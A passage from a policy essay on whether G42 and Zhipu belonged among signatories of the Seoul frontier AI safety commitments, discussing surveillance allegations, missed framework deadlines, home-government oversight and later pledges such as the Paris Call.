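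Signing does not by itself ensure that a company addresses a risk, though. Zhipu signed but has published no threshold, while DeepSeek has published a policy on severe risks without ever signing. Zhipu's signature did give outsiders a dated promise to hold the company to. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, predicted in the same release that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and they have done so in Zhipu's case.

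If firms are admitted for their capability, Zhipu qualifies, since GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released. Jais, G42's Arabic language model, is not capable enough to qualify G42.

On capability alone, MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that specialises in AI, now seems to have a better claim to be a Seoul signatory than G42, although it is not one. In September 2026 it released the open-weight model K2 Horizon 375B. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 47 points on its index of general ability, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reports that the university's institute launched it together with five other models.

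The better argument for admitting G42 is its computing power. It can now buy advanced American chips without a licence, and it is building a large AI campus, so it may soon run other companies' most capable models or train one of its own. It also wants such models to be open. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group started by NVIDIA, and Peng Xiao called open frontier models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A firm that signs before it reaches the frontier can write its rules while they still restrict it little. But in May 2024, admitting G42 for this reason would have been a bet on its future, and the hosts did not present it as one.

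### The case against

The British government lent the firms some of its own standing by the way it presented the commitments. Rishi Sunak said in the release that the commitments "ensure" that the leading companies "will provide transparency and accountability", which was more than he could know. The government also printed statements from both firms about their own sense of responsibility, alongside praise for the commitments from respected researchers. Its official page for the commitments describes the signatories as "leading AI organisations". Defenders of the list can say that signing is not an endorsement, because a signature commits the company and not the host. The text of the commitments does contain no endorsement, but the government's presentation of them went further.

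The firms seem to have gained little from signing, since there is no sign that it swayed an official or an investor. The hosts could also have prevented much of the problem with one sentence on the official page saying that they had not examined the signatories' conduct. This objection therefore counts more against how the hosts announced the list than against who was on it.

Critics can also object that a firm gives up almost nothing by signing. The reply is that the promise becomes demanding once it has a deadline and everyone can see who missed it. G42's record supports this to some extent, because the firm met the deadline and took on outside advisers to do so. Zhipu is a counterexample. It missed the deadline, advertised its signature to investors ten months later and raised the money it wanted. The reply holds only if someone imposes consequences for failure, and nobody has imposed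 any on Zhipu.

The strongest objection to admitting G42 concerns the meaning of "safety". A company that supplies a state with surveillance tools is a danger to the dissidents being watched, yet it could still keep every one of the commitments.

Supporters can reply that rivals are able to reach agreements because the agreements are narrow. States have signed arms control treaties without settling their disputes over human rights. A clause on surveillance might have kept away Chinese and Emirati firms, and perhaps some American ones. Governments can also address surveillance separately, as American prosecutors did in the case of the three former DarkMatter managers.

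This is a fair answer to anyone who wants one pledge to cover everything. But "AI safety" sounds broader than weapons and loss of control, and a reader who sees G42's name under that heading can't tell that the commitments don't cover its police work. Many arms treaties also provide for inspections, which the Seoul commitments do not.

In the preamble, archived by AGORA, companies promise to report their models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Under the existing text, then, the hosts could ask G42 whether tracking a government's critics is an inappropriate use. The answer would bind G42 only for frontier models, so it would not cover the systems that its subsidiary Presight sells to police for searching phones.

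### When the home government is part of the problem

The Seoul commitments treat a company's home government as a check on the company. Under them, risk assessments should also consider results from "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", which lets that government choose further evaluators. G42's home government is its alleged surveillance client, and that government's national security adviser chairs the company. Zhipu allegedly helps to modernise its home government's military.

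An official who wants a capability is unlikely to call it intolerable. Sharing confidential test results could do more direct harm. If a test shows that a model can break into phones, a company would be keeping its promise by passing the result to an agency that wants to break into phones. The agency would treat the result as a reason to use the model rather than as the warning a safety team would see in it.

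A home government may also restrict a model for its own reasons. Popa reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models, while Zhipu's founder was arguing for openness. Such limits might keep dangerous weights from foreign criminals, but they would not restrain the Chinese authorities, and they would also keep the weights from foreign testers, who have produced most of the public evidence about Zhipu's models.

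Part of this objection has good answers. Neither government needs the clause to see test results. China already requires security assessments of many AI models, and Sheikh Tahnoon could ask for G42's results as its chairman. American and British agencies also spy, and they too see test results that the public does not. The flaw in the clause therefore affects every signatory, but it matters more where courts, legislators and reporters cannot question the security services.

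The wording also leaves room for a remedy, since companies consult their governments only "as appropriate" and may consult other trusted actors as well. The hosts could require each company to consult and name at least one qualified body that its home government does not control. G42 has already done this with METR and SaferAI. Zhipu would have to find an adviser, and its place on the US Entity List might deter American candidates.

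A later pledge goes some way towards this. In November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call (full text in Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and to accept those authorities' oversight. If G42 signed, the authority would presumably be Emirati. But the text also calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", which the Seoul commitments leave optional. Its paragraph on developers weakens this by requiring them to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

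### Two different decisions

The allegations against G42, including those in Gallagher's letter, were already public when the hosts admitted it. British and Korean officials may have judged the allegations unproven, irrelevant to severe risks, or less important than having a Gulf company on the list. Any of these reasons would have been defensible, but the officials have not published one. Refusing G42 would have penalised it partly on inference. Asking it to explain its links to DarkMatter and ToTok before it signed would have been fairer, and would have taken the hosts little effort.

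Zhipu's case raises the question of removal rather than admission, because the United States put it on the Entity List almost eight months after it signed. The hosts could have reconsidered its place three weeks after the listing, on 7 February 2025, when the British government updated the official list of signatories. Instead, as MLex reported, the update added more Chinese companies, just as the United States government was trying to isolate the best-known Chinese signatory.

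Leaving Zhipu on the list that day was reasonable. The only new point against it was one sentence from an American committee, with no published evidence, and Zhipu had not yet missed any Seoul deadline. When the Paris summit opened three days later, Zhipu had published no framework. That gave the hosts a much better reason to act, because Zhipu itself had failed to do what it promised, and anyone could check this.

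### What conditions could the hosts set?

The table compares the main options by what they would cost and what they would probably have done to each firm.

| Option | Main cost | Likely effect on G42 | Likely effect on Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude firms that face serious allegations | Hosts must judge disputed claims | No Seoul deadline, so perhaps no framework | Probably none in May 2024 |
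| Require a framework before listing a firm | A very short list at first | Joins in February 2025 | Still outside |
| Add a human-rights clause | Some firms refuse; hard to check | Could bring police work into scope | Small, as it already claims to ban abusive surveillance |
| Show each firm's compliance on the official list | A little official work | Shows a framework but no published audit | Shows no framework |
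| Suspend firms that do not publish | Loses signatories from several countries | None | Suspended until it publishes |
| Suspend firms after sanctions | Gives other governments a veto | None so far | Suspended on unpublished evidence |

Exclusion would have prevented both firms from citing their signatures to promote themselves, though nobody has found that signing improved G42's reputation. Excluding G42 might also have meant losing its framework, which is among the better evidence that signing changed what a company did.

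Requiring companies to publish a framework before signing would have been too strict in May 2024, when it might have cut the list from sixteen names to three. The hosts could instead have listed each company provisionally when it agreed to publish a framework, and as a full signatory only once it had done so. G42 would have become a full signatory in February 2025, and Zhipu could not have presented itself to investors as one.

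A voluntary AI pledge can mention rights. In a pledge text from September 2024, the EU AI Office (2024) included a promise to explain decisions to people when an AI system has harmed their "health, safety or fundamental rights". That promise helps because it is specific. A general promise to respect human rights would probably achieve little, given how members of the UN Global Compact behaved. A clause requiring companies to report how many police and intelligence uses they had approved or refused would be more useful. American signatories that sell to police forces and armies would be equally bound by it, and some of them might well object.

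Publishing each company's compliance is the easiest of these options. METR already keeps such a record, but investors who check the official list will not see it there. Under the EU text, companies also agree to let the AI Office publish their pledges and commit to reporting on the results. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* goes further with a form on which companies tick what they do and then describe it. One box, on testing models in many languages, comes from a pledge that companies made in India in 2026. The Seoul hosts could do the same for thresholds, audits and test results. However, a tick would show only that a document exists, so a poor framework would earn the same tick as a good one. Links to the documents and the date of the latest outside audit would help.

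Suspending signatories that fail to publish would give that column some force. The trade associations whose codes did not attract the worst polluters had expelled members, though this is thin evidence. Suspension would also be very damaging politically. If it had applied to every signatory that had published nothing by December 2025, no Chinese company would have remained on a list whose hosts had advertised its reach. A grace period and automatic reinstatement on publication would reduce the damage. A two-year limit like the Global Compact's, counted from the Paris summit, would give Zhipu until February 2027.

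Suspending firms after sanctions is the worst option for this purpose. The United States, which sanctioned Zhipu, was not a host and did not accuse the firm of breaking the Seoul commitments. If any government's sanctions counted, Beijing could get American companies suspended by sanctioning them, but if only Western sanctions counted, Chinese companies would have good reason to see the list as a Western club. The hosts could instead ask a sanctioned firm for a public explanation, which would leave it bound by its promise.

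With provisional listing, an official record of compliance and suspension after a fixed grace period, the hosts would have judged both firms by what they did after signing. These measures would not have addressed surveillance. To address it, the hosts would have needed to question G42 before it signed, and ideally ask every other firm the same questions.

### Whom did later pledges let in?

Neither firm appears on the published lists of signatories for two later pledges. One is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary. *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian companies as signatories.

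G42 and Zhipu missed little by not joining the Indian commitments, which do not address severe risks. According to Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’*, companies promised to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a wider shift from safety towards adoption and development. There appears to be no published account of how India chose the signatories or whether it approached either firm.

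The Paris Call is closer to the Seoul commitments. The version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* published by the French president's office (Élysée, 2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Developers who sign promise to be able to shut down models within their control. They also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, the removal of a model's trained refusals, which matters especially for open-weight developers like Zhipu.

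The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch version from the following day names nine countries and nine companies, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. G42, Zhipu, the UAE and China are on neither list, but Bahrain signed, so France did not limit the pledge to democracies.

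Invitations may explain much of this. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names seven companies whose leaders took part in the meeting, all of them on the first list of signatories, but no Chinese or Emirati participant. France may not have invited any, or those invited may have declined. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and the United States did not sign either, so Chinese and Emirati firms were not alone in staying out. It also quotes CeSIA, a French safety group, as saying that the declaration lacks teeth.

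Past compliance does not seem to have been a condition for signing the Paris declaration. Mistral signed, although it had published no framework by the end of 2025. The Paris text sets no entry test and no procedure for removing signatories. The Canadian version says the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so Zhipu could still ask to join. Nothing in the text would require it to publish its overdue framework first.
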